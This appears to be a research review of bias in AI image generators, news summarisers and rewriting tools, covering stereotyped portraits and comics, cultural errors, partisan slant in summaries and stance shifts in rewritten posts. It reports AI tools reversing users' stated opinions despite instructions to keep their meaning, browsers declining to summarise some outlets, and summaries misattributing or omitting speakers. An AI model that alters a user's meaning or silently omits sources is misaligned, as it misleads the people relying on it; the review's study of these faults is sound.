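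On photographs of real people with known shades, the judge was off by 0.93 of a shade on average, compared with 1.46 for 60 volunteers. Random errors of that size would largely cancel out over hundreds of portraits, but errors that varied with income would not, for example if a model showed poorer people in dimmer light.

The study is good evidence that these models connect wealth with lighter skin. Maurya and colleagues also say that the models amplify this connection, but the study doesn't show that, because they didn't compare the portraits with the real relationship between income and skin tone. In many countries, people with darker skin do have lower incomes. The requests were all in English, and Maurya and colleagues point out that the same requests in Hindi might bring in caste, which income doesn't capture.

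### Photos, storyboards and comics

Unlike a portrait, a comic has to show its characters doing something. Park, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, gave six models 140 requests, half in English and half in Korean, and asked for each as a photo, a storyboard and a four-panel comic. Every request described two people and a situation without saying who played which part. One request involved a truck driver and an optometrist, and the model had to decide which of them failed to help with an event.

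The researchers labelled an image stereotypical if it showed the person a stereotype would suggest in the role, counter-stereotypical if it showed the other person in the role, and neutral if this was unclear. Of the photos produced by the four commercial models, two from OpenAI and two from Google, 25.9% were stereotypical. The share was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics, bringing the share for comics to about 44%.

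Much of this increase occurs because comics have to assign the parts. On average across the four models in the paper, about 62% of the photos were neutral, compared with only about 18% of the comics. Counter-stereotypical results therefore increased as well, from about 12% of photos to about 37% of comics. Stereotypes were more common in the comics overall, but among the pictures that did assign the parts, a smaller share of comics followed the stereotype (roughly 54%, compared with 69% of photos).

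The comics also contained prejudice that these labels don't measure. When the characters failed to help, the pictures showed the truck driver as confused and incompetent but the optometrist as busy. Some attempts to disown a stereotype made it worse, such as a caption saying that an employer had rejected a character "not only because of his facial tattoos". In a small trial with 24 videos, Google's Veo 3.1 added canned laughter after the truck driver's failure.

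Stereotypical results were also 7.2 percentage points more common for Korean requests than for English ones. Poor understanding of Korean is an unlikely cause, because a model that misses the details of a request tends to draw a neutral picture. A low bias score can therefore simply mean that a model is bad at following instructions. The two older open models in the study, FLUX.1 [dev] and SDXL, produced neutral results 93.6% of the time, mostly because they failed to draw the people and situations described.

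Korean requests also produced cultural errors that an audit counting only stereotypes would have missed. Speech bubbles mixed Korean with English, Japanese or Chinese, and ordinary scenes showed Western people or old-fashioned East Asian scenery. When a request mentioned a designer dress, some models drew a wedding dress.

### Judgments by people from the country shown

There are no statistics for cultural accuracy like those for the workforce, so people who know the culture have to set the standard. In *CulturalFrames*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) prepared 983 requests about family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and important dates in ten countries. Four models generated 3,637 images from these requests, and three people from the relevant country rated each image.

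The study separates what a request states from what it takes for granted. "A bride and groom exchanging vows at their Hindu wedding" mentions two people, but Indian viewers also expect a sacred fire and a priest. Raters gave images less than full marks for matching the request 44% of the time, a figure that includes partial matches. Of these lower ratings, 68% involved something the request had stated (about 30% of all ratings) and 49% something it had left unsaid (about 22%), with some overlap.

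In Japan and Iran, most complaints were about things the request hadn't stated, such as missing rituals or the wrong clothing. In Canada, Germany, Poland and Brazil, about two thirds concerned mismatches with the words of the request. Raters in Europe and South America often struggled to find anything specific to their country in the pictures, and generic pictures have fewer cultural details to object to. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily show that the models understand German customs better than Japanese ones.

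*CuRe* (2025) asks simpler questions about more countries. It uses 300 named things from 64 countries, such as dishes, hats, bridges and festivals. Three people from the relevant country looked at images of each thing from three open models and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to find it in their country. For one of the models, FLUX.1 [dev], the ratings averaged 3.29 for North America and between 2.62 and 2.84 for every other continent. Europe, at 2.77, did no better than Africa or Asia. This fits the finding in *Exposing Blindspots* that requests naming no country produce American-looking pictures, and it suggests that the default is better described as American than as Western.

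Some of the errors in CuRe were basic. A request for *pabellón criollo*, a Venezuelan dish, produced a picture of a building, and one for a *Hardangerbunad*, a Norwegian folk costume, produced a picture of a fjord. The requests gave only the name, so adding "a dish" or "a costume" might well have improved the results.

One Norwegian rater still gave the fjord 5 out of 5, while remarking that it wasn't a costume. The score was reasonable, since raters were judging whether the thing in the picture exists in Norway, and fjords do. Raters also weighed details differently. For Shanghai's Yangpu Bridge, one gave 1 because the tower looked European, and another gave 5 because the scene looked like any modern Chinese bridge. With three raters per image, disagreements like this make the score for any single item unreliable, though averages over many items are steadier.

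### Mixed-up neighbours and borrowed symbols

Image models often produce similar images for countries that are near each other. *Exposing Blindspots* tested five open models on scenes from China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States, covering 36 subjects from houses to religious rituals. A program sorted the images into groups that looked alike. Two sets of images scored close to 1 if they fell into the same groups in the same proportions. China and Korea scored 0.89, and Kenya and Nigeria scored 0.86. Images of the United States and images from prompts that named no country also scored 0.89.

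A high score doesn't prove an error, because neighbouring countries share food, clothes and building styles. But Kenya and Nigeria are on opposite sides of Africa, and the paper's examples include mistakes such as Japanese styling in Chinese scenes, the wrong traditional dress for Korea and safari scenery in Nigeria.

Image generators can also reduce a country's culture to a single example. A model that drew clouds of coloured powder for every Indian festival would depict Diwali as if it were Holi. Raters in CulturalFrames marked "festival", "ceremony" and "wedding" among the words most often badly depicted. Nayak and colleagues made only one image per request and model, so the main ratings can't show how often a model uses the same celebration for different requests. In a separate check, repeating a request produced fairly similar pictures, which makes this habit plausible but doesn't measure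 how common it is.

Users who get the wrong country might try to correct the picture with an editing tool. *Exposing Blindspots* tested editing models by giving them the same instruction five times in a row, to make an image represent a given subject in a given country. Seventeen people, two or three from each country, rated the original and edited versions. By the fifth edit, the average rating had fallen by about 55% for Nigeria and 54% for the United States, but only about 20% for India and 17% for Kenya.

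The paper interprets this as a loss of cultural accuracy, but the rating averaged two scores, one for cultural representation and one for image quality. Repeated editing could lower it just by making the picture uglier. The steep fall for the United States supports this explanation, since these models should be best at depicting American scenes. The decline isn't inevitable, because ratings for one of the five models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, hardly fell.

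The cultural problem is clearer in single edits. When the researchers asked two editing models to transform a scene into another country's style, the models kept the layout and poses but added surface symbols, such as flags or colours associated with the country. The buildings, signs and clothes were often still wrong for that country. People usually kept their original skin tone and features when the target was a country such as Nigeria. The models also tended to turn photographic scenes into paintings or drawings unless the target was the United States.

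Another test began with a green mannequin on a white background. The models had to add, in turn, a local setting, text in the local script, food, clothing and traditional accessories. The text was often gibberish, and image quality was lowest at the last step, when the models added accessories. Local viewers would notice these details first, but viewers from elsewhere might see only that the picture looked foreign.

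### Automatic scores and older models

Paying people from dozens of countries to rate pictures is expensive, so developers often rely on automatic scores. The most common, CLIPScore, estimates how closely an image matches its description. In the repeated-editing test, CLIPScore rose by an average of 0.7% while the human ratings fell sharply, so a developer who tracked only CLIPScore would have thought the edits were working.

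Newer scores use a language model that can look at images. In CulturalFrames, the best of them had a correlation of 0.31 with people's ratings of how well an image matched the request. Nayak and colleagues call this poor, but it wasn't far below the human raters' correlation of 0.38 with each other. The explanations were much worse than the scores, with one program's averaging 2.19 on a scale from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the faults people had pointed out. A developer could use such a score to compare two models, but would learn little from it about what to fix.

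Many of the cultural findings come from open models, which researchers can run cheaply and under fixed settings. Those models may do worse than the products most people use. In CulturalFrames, OpenAI's GPT-Image scored 0.85 out of 1 for matching the request and Google's Imagen 3 scored 0.79, while the open models Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1 [dev] scored 0.66 and 0.63. *Exposing Blindspots* and CuRe report human ratings only for open models, so their error rates shouldn't be applied to current commercial tools.

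Image generators that make better-looking pictures don't necessarily depict cultures better. Ratings from general quality contests, where people choose between two images, imply that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large would beat the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5 about 93% of the time. In CuRe, it led by only 2.99 to 2.72 on the five-point scale. Stereotyping also persists in newer products. Park and colleagues found it in GPT-Image-2, which OpenAI released in 2026.

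### Political content in images

There is very little evidence about politics in generated images. None of these studies set out to test how image generators depict conservatives, socialists or the supporters of any party. Park and colleagues took their requests from a collection that includes political orientation, but they left that category out. It was one of five that they considered hard to show visually or could find in only one language.

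The studies' few findings about politicians concern refusals and gender. CuRe groups politicians with actors, writers, activists and others as famous people. OpenAI's older model DALL-E 3 produced only 33.5% of the images requested in that category, because its safety filters blocked the rest, compared with 78.5% or more in every other category. The published figure doesn't separate politicians from the rest of the group, so it can't show whether the filters treated politicians differently, let alone one party's politicians. In *Exposing Blindspots*, "president" produced mostly men, based on ten images from each of five models. Every US president so far has been a man, so this isn't clearly a bias when compared with the real world.

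Park and colleagues found that models repeatedly drew a North Korean defector with military-style elements or worn-out clothes, which is the closest example here of a politically loaded portrayal. A reader could find such a figure threatening or pitiable, much as the pictures of asylum seekers in the invented news story could push readers in opposite directions. But the researchers were studying stereotypes about nationality, not support for a policy, and they didn't measure what viewers thought of the defector.

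These results don't justify calling any image generator left-wing or right-wing. To test for political bias, researchers could request "a conservative voter" and "a progressive voter" with all other words unchanged, generate a few hundred images of each, and compare age, clothes, setting and expression. They would also need viewers from both sides to judge the images, because a pickup truck or a protest sign may look flattering to one group and insulting to the other.

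## Summaries compared with their sources

A summary can be compared with its source, unlike a chatbot's essay or a generated portrait. Researchers still have to decide whether a summary of a partisan article should keep the article's slant or be neutral. If a summary makes the article's tone more neutral, one study can count the change as less bias and another as a loss of fidelity.

### News summaries in three browsers

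Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet have built-in assistants that summarise whatever page is open. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, used all three to summarise 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets, five left-leaning, five centrist and five right-leaning. This produced 41,331 summaries, one per article from each browser. The AI model GPT-5.2 rated every article and summary on a five-point scale from far left to far right. It also rated their stance towards Democrats and towards Republicans as negative, neutral or positive.

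Slant usually fell when it changed at all. On average, the browsers reduced it in 28.3% of left-leaning articles and 33.3% of right-leaning ones, and 94.7% of neutral articles got neutral summaries. The results for the two parties were less even. This table shows how often a summary was more neutral than its article:

| Article's stance | Articles | Average | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
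| Pro-Republican | 835 | 41.2% | 53% | 40% | 31% |
| Anti-Republican | 4,203 | 22.6% | 24% | 24% | 20% |
| Pro-Democratic | 752 | 34.9% | 37% | 38% | 30% |
| Anti-Democratic | 2,136 | 33.3% | 37% | 33% | 30% |

To explain the gap between 41.2% and 22.6%, Xia and colleagues read 20 of the articles with their summaries. Favourable articles often made their case through positive wording, emphasis and one-sided quotation, which are easily lost in a summary. Hostile articles contained substantive criticism, which was often the main content and so survived. This alone does not explain why the gap is much smaller for the Democrats, at under two points. The team also observed that anti-Republican articles tended to focus on the criticism throughout, while criticism of Democrats was often a side theme in an article that praised Republicans. Of the anti-Democratic articles, 27% were also pro-Republican,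 while 14% of the anti-Republican articles were also pro-Democratic.

This explanation is plausible for Chrome and Comet, although it rests on five articles of each kind. Those two browsers toned down praise of Republicans about as often as praise of Democrats, so their unusual figure is the low one for criticism of Republicans. Edge, however, toned down praise of Republicans (53%) much more often than praise of Democrats (37%). For example, Comet reported that an article called it misleading to blame Trump for something, while Edge wrote that the article discussed whether Trump was responsible. Edge also sometimes introduced its summary as "neutral" instead of "concise", for 6.6% of pro-Republican articles but only 1.9% of pro-Democratic ones. Xia and colleagues accept that Edge may have a real bias here.

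In the published counts, there were 1.18 left-leaning articles for every right-leaning one. The ratio was 1.08 in the summaries from Chrome and Comet, but 1.69 in those from Edge. A person who relied on Edge would have seen less slant overall, but a larger share of the slanted summaries would have leaned left.

Despite the headline gap, the browsers' summaries were slightly more favourable to both parties than the articles were. Anti-Republican articles were much more common than pro-Republican ones, so the browsers softened about 950 of them (22.6%), compared with about 340 pro-Republican articles. If a positive stance counts as +1 and a negative one as −1, the average stance towards Republicans rose from −0.24 in the articles to about −0.2 in each browser's summaries. The average for Democrats rose from −0.10 to between −0.07 and −0.06. The difference between the two averages hardly changed.

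The direction of the change also depended on the topic. On immigration, the browsers toned down 36% of right-leaning articles and 16% of left-leaning ones. They gave 10% of neutral articles a left-leaning summary and 2% a right-leaning one. On Israel and the Middle East, they toned down left-leaning articles more often (45%, against 33% of right-leaning ones). An overall average would therefore be a poor guide to how a browser might treat the invented story about the asylum centre.

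Two right-wing sites, Breitbart and ZeroHedge, are missing from these results because the browsers consistently declined to summarise their pages. Comet attributed this to the user's or organisation's settings, but the real reason is unclear. Leaving the sites out was reasonable for a study of summaries, but the audit's figures therefore omit what may be the most unequal treatment it found.

Summaries may also look more neutral because they are short and give a judge less text to assess. The judge agreed fairly well with a human rater, matching 80% of the slant ratings in a check of 25 articles and their 75 summaries. But the audit had no human-written summaries for comparison, so it could not show how much slant any summary of that length tends to lose.

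In an average summary, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences and contradicted 2.5%, and the rest could not be confirmed from the article. Many of the errors came from merging speakers, so that "A said X" and "B said Y" became "A and B said X and Y". Such errors add little to a count of wrong sentences, but they change who holds which view. In the asylum story, for example, merging speakers could attribute a complaint about waits at the doctor's surgery to the charity worker.

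### Changing only a name or a gender

The gap in the browser audit is hard to interpret because articles that praise a party differ in many other ways from articles that attack it. A swap test avoids this problem by summarising the same text twice with one detail changed.

Zhou and Tan (2023), in *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, swapped the names of Donald Trump and Joe Biden in news articles. In otherwise identical articles, the summaries gave Trump less emphasis than Biden and portrayed him more as an individual and less as part of an administration. The programs tested are now mainly of historical interest. Swapping the names can also make an article obviously false, which is a bigger problem with newer models. If a model has learned which president signed a law, differences in its summary may come from the error rather than the name.

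Steen and Markert (2024), in *Bias in News Summarization*, tested summarisers on realistic generated articles in which they could control the gender of the people mentioned, because real articles about men and women already differ. They separated inclusion bias from hallucination bias, where summaries invent or misattribute material about some groups more than others. Gender made little difference to what the summarisers selected from a single article, but the material they invented was biased towards men.

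Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models in Long-Term Care*, took the care records of 617 older people from a London local authority and made a version of each with the gender reversed. In its summaries, Google's Gemma described men's physical and mental health problems more directly and more often played down women's. It described one man as having a complex medical history and poor mobility, but when the same record was about a woman, it described her as independent despite her limitations. A social worker who read only the summaries might well offer the man more help.

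Meta's Llama 3 showed no difference between men and women on any of Rickman's measures, so summarising doesn't inevitably produce the fault. Both models date from 2024, and the result is weak evidence about the products that councils use now. Passing also wouldn't show that a summariser is accurate, since it could play down men's and women's needs equally.

Swapping the gender in a care record works well as a test for bias because a person's gender shouldn't change how a summary describes poor mobility. Swapping political parties works less well. In an article about abortion, it would give each party the other's policies, so the summaries could differ for good reason.

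### Default summaries and partisan ones

Another way to look for political lean is to ask a model for partisan summaries and check which of them its ordinary summary resembles. *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral* (Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, 2024) did this with 20,344 American articles on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Four models, all now old, wrote a default, a pro-Democratic and a pro-Republican summary of each article.

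The researchers then trained classifiers to tell the default summaries from each partisan set. An accuracy of 50% would mean that the two sets were indistinguishable. Their index is

polarisation = accuracy against the Democratic set − accuracy against the Republican set.

If a classifier could distinguish the default summaries from the Democratic set 60% of the time and from the Republican set 69% of the time, the index would be −9 points, meaning the default was closer to the Democratic version. The actual results tended to be negative, with the largest gaps on guns (−9.49 points) and healthcare (−6.14).

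Vijay and colleagues call this a pro-Democratic bias, but the index does not compare summaries with their articles. They collected the articles through Google News, and if those articles already resembled the Democratic versions, a faithful summary would get a negative score. A fair summariser would also get a negative score if it exaggerated when imitating a Republican. The finding is compatible with the browser audit, where left-leaning articles outnumbered right-leaning ones before any browser had summarised them.

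Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, gave newer models a similar task. Nine models summarised 1,000 articles in about 100 tokens (fewer than 100 words), once faithfully and once each from a left, centrist and right perspective. An AI judge, Gemini 3 Pro, then labelled every summary as left, centre or right. The table shows how often the label matched the perspective requested, for the five commercial models and one of the open ones:

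| Model | Left requested | Right requested |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.3% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5% | 61.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.4% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.9% | 32.4% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 6.8% |

When a summary missed its target, the judge nearly always called it centrist. Every model in the table also scored lower on right-leaning summaries than on left-leaning ones. The models may tend to avoid writing from the right, or Gemini may be less likely to recognise right-leaning text. The results can't distinguish between these explanations because Gemini was the only judge and also rated its own summaries.

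The faithful summaries are more relevant to ordinary use, but the evidence that they move articles towards the centre is weaker than it looks. For the commercial models, the judge's label matched the article's reference label only 41% to 44% of the time. But when Gemini, the judge, labelled 12,000 original articles in a separate test, its agreement with the reference labels had a kappa of 0.205, which implies that it matched only about 47% of them. Word-for-word copies of the articles would therefore have scored around 47%. Most of the mismatch could come from the judge, and only a few percentage points from the summaries.

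Kennedy and colleagues suggest that cautious safety training pushes models towards centrist language, and that Grok is more expressive because it has fewer such restraints. They didn't test this by comparing versions of a model with and without that training.

### Losing the moral language

A summary can keep every fact in an article and still drop the author's judgment of them. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (2025) is about moral framing, the use of words that imply approval or blame, whether in the journalist's own sentences or in quotations. If the charity worker in the asylum story called the tents "a disgrace", a summary might say that charities had raised concerns about accommodation, which keeps the worker's position but leaves out the accusation.

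To preserve moral language in summaries, *News is More than a Collection of Facts* first identifies the morally charged words in an article, then lists them in the prompt with an instruction to keep as many as possible in a summary of no more than 200 words. In one version, human annotators supply the list, which shows what the method could achieve with a reliable list but requires people to mark up every article. In another, a trained classifier supplies the list, which is practical for everyday use. The method kept more of the moral language than existing approaches did, without lowering the overall quality of the summaries.

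Keeping a source's charged words in a summary helps only if the summary also says who used them. "Families are living in disgraceful tents" keeps the moral language but presents the charity worker's opinion as the summariser's. An instruction to keep charged words should therefore also require attribution.

This aim also directly conflicts with the browser audit's scale, which would count the milder wording as an improvement. Anger fell in 56.1% of the articles that expressed it. Xia and colleagues see benefits in calmer news, but they point out that journalists use tone and emphasis to convey how urgent or important something is. The calmer version may be better for a reader who wants to know what happened, but it would mislead one who wants to know what a columnist thinks.

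### Five measures for several articles

Many tools combine several articles into one summary, which raises the question of how much each source should contribute. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) presents FairNews, a dataset of 742 articles about 181 news events, with at least one article each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets for every event. The political labels come from AllSides, which rates news outlets, so they describe the publisher and not the individual article.

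Huang and colleagues score each summary in five ways:

- Neutralisation is the share of sentences with a neutral tone.
- Equal fairness is the gap between the most and least represented political side, based on a classifier that labels each sentence left, centre or right.
- Ratio fairness is the distance between the political mix of the sources and that of the summary.
- Entity coverage is the share of the people, places and organisations named in the sources that also appear in the summary.
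- Entity sentiment similarity compares the tone towards the two most frequently mentioned names before and after summarising.

The equality gap and ratio fairness are easiest to understand with an example. Suppose three papers cover the asylum centre, one from each political category, and two tools summarise all three articles. The percentages are the political mix of each text:

| | Left | Centre | Right | Equality gap | Distance from sources |
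|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three articles | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Summary A | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Summary B | 10% | 40% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Both summaries have an equality gap of 0.40, which is the largest share minus the smallest (50% − 10%). Ratio fairness uses the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of moving needed to turn one mix into the other. Moving between the centre and either side counts as one step, and moving between left and right counts as two. Turning the articles' mix into summary A's moves 6.7 points from centre to left and 16.7 from centre to right, a total of 23.3 points, or 0.23. For summary B, 23.3 points leave the left. Of these, 6.7 go one step to the centre and 16.7 go two steps to the right, which gives 6.7 + 33.3 = 40 points, or 0.40. Summary B gets the worse score because it moved material from left to right.

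The two measures can also conflict, just as equal time and fidelity to the source do. If two of four articles came from the left and one each from the centre and the right, a summary that matched those proportions would have a perfect distance of 0 but an equality gap of 0.25.

To measure ratio fairness, Huang and colleagues give the whole summary to the classifier, without dividing it into political portions, and treat the classifier's confidence in each label as that label's share of the text. But 50% confidence that a text leans right doesn't mean that half the text leans right, so the published distances are less precise than they appear.

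### What thirteen models did with balanced sources

Huang and colleagues tested 13 open models from Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. When the left, centre and right contributed equal numbers of articles, each should have made up about 0.33 of the output. The centre's share ranged from 0.041 to 0.223. The right's share was larger than the left's in ten models and reached 0.656 in the largest Gemma model. The smallest Qwen model leaned left, with the left's share at 0.541.

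Huang and colleagues say that this agrees with the results of Vijay and colleagues. The two teams agree only that the summaries were not neutral, but the biases they found were mostly in opposite directions.

The apparent lack of centrist summaries could be a fault of the classifier. The source articles' labels came from their publishers, but a program labelled the summaries. If that program seldom recognises centrist writing, every summariser would appear to lose centrist content, as all 13 did. Running the program on the original articles would show whether it also labels few or none of them centrist. Without that check, the share of summaries labelled centrist is weak evidence that the models removed anything.

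The paper's title refers to its finding that medium-sized models tended to be fairer than the largest ones. Llama's model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) beat its 70-billion one on all five measures, and Gemma's 12-billion model beat its 27-billion one on four. Qwen's 7-billion model beat its 72-billion one on only three, and the larger model had a much higher share of neutral sentences (53%, against 41%). "Bigger isn't better" is therefore a reasonable warning, but which Qwen model is fairer depends on which measure matters to the user.

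Huang and colleagues illustrate flaws in the measures with a summary of articles about the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. Trump's lawyer Rudy Giuliani had attacked, in vivid terms, a judge's decision to jail Paul Manafort, Trump's former campaign chairman. The summary said that Giuliani criticised the decision because he didn't think Manafort's actions were severe enough for jail. This wording kept his reason but lost the force of his objection, and its mildness helped the summary score as more neutral than its sources. The sentiment measure also treated sentences in which Giuliani criticises someone as negative about Giuliani, confusing his attitude with the summary's attitude to him.

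### Asking for a fairer summary

Huang and colleagues also tried four prompts on the medium-sized models. One told the model to avoid political bias and separate facts from opinions. Another described it as an unbiased assistant. A third, structured prompt gave detailed guidance, such as representing several viewpoints and adding no opinions of its own. The fourth, which they call the reference prompt, named each article's publisher and political leaning and asked for proportional treatment.

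The structured prompt helped most consistently, but no prompt improved every measure. Entity coverage fell below its starting level in all three model families, so summaries meant to be fairer mentioned fewer of the people and organisations involved. Tone towards the main figures hardly changed under any prompt.

The reference prompt produced the largest gain in neutral sentences and the largest loss of quality. For Llama's 8-billion-parameter model, the overlap in wording with the source articles fell from about 0.37 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss may be partly due to incompatible instructions in the prompt, which required the model to preserve the original sentiment towards people and policies without softening it, but also to use a neutral tone when possible.

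The researchers then had the largest model in each family compare the family's summaries in pairs and choose the fairest. This improved equal fairness for Llama and did almost nothing for Qwen. For Gemma, it improved ratio fairness but made most of the other scores worse. Choosing among several summaries can't help much if they all share the same fault, or if the judging model can't detect it.

### Speakers left out of parliamentary debates

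A parliamentary debate may have dozens of speakers, and a summary should represent each of them accurately. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) tested five models on 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches.

They first had to replace the usual way of scoring summaries, which compares the whole summary with the whole debate and can miss a serious error. In their example, John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls the plan a waste of money and Ringo prefers pastries. A common measure of similarity in meaning scored a faithful summary at 0.79, one that reversed John's and Paul's views at 0.72, and a legitimate paraphrase at only 0.62.

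Cunningham and colleagues instead had another model read only the summary and reconstruct what each person had said, then compared each reconstruction with the original speech. On this test, the faithful summary scored 0.77, the paraphrase 0.56 and the reversed version 0.50. The method also separates the two kinds of bias that Steen and Markert defined. A speaker has been left out if little of their speech can be recovered, and misrepresented if the summary attributes things to them that the speech doesn't support.

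Speaking order had the strongest effect. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 represented early speakers best, while the smaller models Phi-4 and Gemma 3 gave more weight to the end of the debate and left out many speakers in the middle entirely. GPT-5 was the least affected. Speaking order can make a summary politically biased even if the model has no political preference. If most opponents of the asylum centre had spoken in the middle of the council's debate, a summary that left out many of the middle speakers would make the opposition look smaller than it was.

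FairNews showed no such effect. Putting a left, centre or right article first made no significant difference in any of 195 comparisons. The two results are compatible, because the debates averaged about 25 speeches and so had far more material in the middle than the FairNews events, which had about four articles each. The FairNews measures also track political mix, tone and names, so they could easily miss the disappearance of one source.

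Even when speaking order was controlled for, the Claude models represented left-of-centre parties more fully than others. Their summaries mainly included more of what those parties' speakers said, rather than reporting it more accurately. Phi-4 had a similar lean, but the researchers could measure it only after reducing the order effect, because the original summaries left out too many speakers from every party.

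Speakers of languages other than English also scored lower, especially in the Claude models' summaries, and the gap remained when the models worked from the official English translations. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that those translations had already lost information. Their measure may also be partly responsible, because it compared an English reconstruction with the speech in its original language, and the two were in the same language only for English speakers. The evidence for a language bias in the summaries is therefore weaker than the evidence on speaking order.

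Telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers had no significant effect on the order bias, but dividing the task reduced it. The model first summarised each speech separately under fixed headings: the issue, the speaker's position, the arguments, any proposals and a few quotations. It then combined these summaries into one. A longer version added a step in between, in which the model merged the entries under each heading.

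The longer version reduced the order effect in all five models. With the Claude models and GPT-5, this was partly because it covered the first speakers less completely, who had previously received the most complete treatment. Gaps between parties and between languages remained. Giving every speech its own turn prevents the model from overlooking the middle of a long document, but the model still selects which arguments to keep when it combines the pieces.

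### A crowded centre and a missing one

The browser audit and *Left, Right, or Center?* found that summaries moved towards the centre, while FairNews found hardly any centrist output. The browsers are finished products with their companies' own instructions, whereas FairNews used open models without them. That can't be the main reason for the different results, because Kennedy and colleagues also tested open models. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, was also in FairNews, where only 6.8% of its output was centrist.

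How the text is rated probably matters more. Suppose a summary of the asylum story has one sentence on the resident's fear of longer waits and another on the charity worker's wish to get families out of tents. A judge who reads the whole summary may find it balanced and label it centrist. A classifier that labels each sentence separately may label the first right-leaning and the second left-leaning, which gives a centre share of zero and an equality gap of 0.50. Huang and colleagues used sentence labels for the equality gap and whole-text scores for ratio fairness, but they don't specify which they used for their centre shares, so this explanation is likely but not certain.

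"Centre" also has two meanings in these studies. In the browser audit, the judge used it for writing with no ideological slant. The FairNews classifier was trained on news articles with political labels, so it used the category for text that resembled centrist journalism. A plain list of both sides' arguments could have no slant and still not resemble a centrist news report.

The number of sources may also have a real effect. A summariser that drops loaded words from a single article moves the text towards the middle, but when given three articles it has to choose among competing accounts. The centrist article may mostly contain facts that all three share, while the left-leaning and right-leaning ones supply the distinctive claims that seem worth including. Researchers could test this by having one model summarise the FairNews articles singly and then in groups, and scoring every summary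 with both kinds of rater.

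## Texts compared before and after AI rewriting

Researchers can test a rewriting tool for bias by using the writer's original draft as the baseline, without first agreeing on what a neutral letter about asylum seekers, for example, would look like. They give the tool many drafts, compare each one with its rewritten version, and look for a consistent shift. Because the writers had no hand in the rewritten versions, the shift must come from the tool or from the way the researchers measured it.

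The drafts have to come from both sides. Suppose a score runs from 0 (firmly against the asylum centre) to 1 (firmly in favour), and three tools rewrite the same two letters:

| | Letter against | Letter in favour | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 0.70 | |
| Tool A | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Tool B | 0.40 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| Tool C | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |

Tool A strengthens both letters and tool C weakens both, so they change what the writers said without helping either side. Only tool B's changes favour one side.

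### Scoring posts before and after

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, ran this test on old Twitter posts about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. They took up to 200 posts from each side of each topic, using a research collection that labelled each post as for or against. They then asked eight open models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to improve the posts, make them more engaging or write a more polished version. Every model had a standing instruction to keep "the user's voice and meaning".

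To score a post, the researchers used programs that turn a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. For each topic they calculated the average list for the posts in favour and the average for the posts against. A new text scored close to 1 if it resembled the first average and close to 0 if it resembled the second. They combined five such programs, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. The shift is then simple:

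shift = score after rewriting − score before.

In one example, someone wryly posted, with a feminist hashtag, that wanting a better world apparently made them ugly. Meta's Llama 3.1 rewrote this as a proud declaration of being "unapologetically beautiful", and the score rose from 0.704 to 0.965.

### Which way the posts moved

Google's Gemma 3 12B shifted posts in favour of feminism, abortion, action on climate change, Clinton and Trump, and against atheism. The other models mostly shifted posts in the same directions, although a few of their shifts were too small to distinguish from chance. In a second task, the models turned single-sentence arguments into posts, and the results included a shift in favour of gun control.

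These averages leave out any post that ended up on the opposite side, because Tsirtsis and colleagues assumed that its author would notice and not publish it. They counted the reversals separately:

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: for to against | Gemma 3 12B: against to for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for to against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against to for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Climate change | 6.4% | 56.7% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
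| Abortion | 1.7% | 16.6% | 0.9% | 5.6% |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.7% | 11.7% | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Donald Trump | 7.9% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Atheism | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |

GPT-5.6 Luna reversed far fewer posts than Gemma, but its reversals on feminism and climate change were just as lopsided. When drafting posts from arguments, Luna turned 20.8% of the arguments against gun control into posts in favour, but only 0.6% of those in favour into posts against. On the death penalty, it turned 11.2% of the arguments in favour into posts against, and 1.6% of those against into posts in favour.

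Many of these shifts are towards progressive positions, but a political lean doesn't explain why Gemma made posts friendlier to both Clinton and Trump, or to religion. A general tendency to make text more upbeat might explain part of the pattern. One sneering post said the country must be desperate to consider a woman over 60 as president. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B rewrote it as praise for "resilience, wisdom", raising the score from 0.035 to 0.985. Another post, which joked about ice cracking in summer and ended with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax, became a sincere warning with the hashtag "ClimateAction". In both cases the model removed the original opinion along with the scorn. Upbeat wording is a less obvious explanation for the results on gun control and the death penalty.

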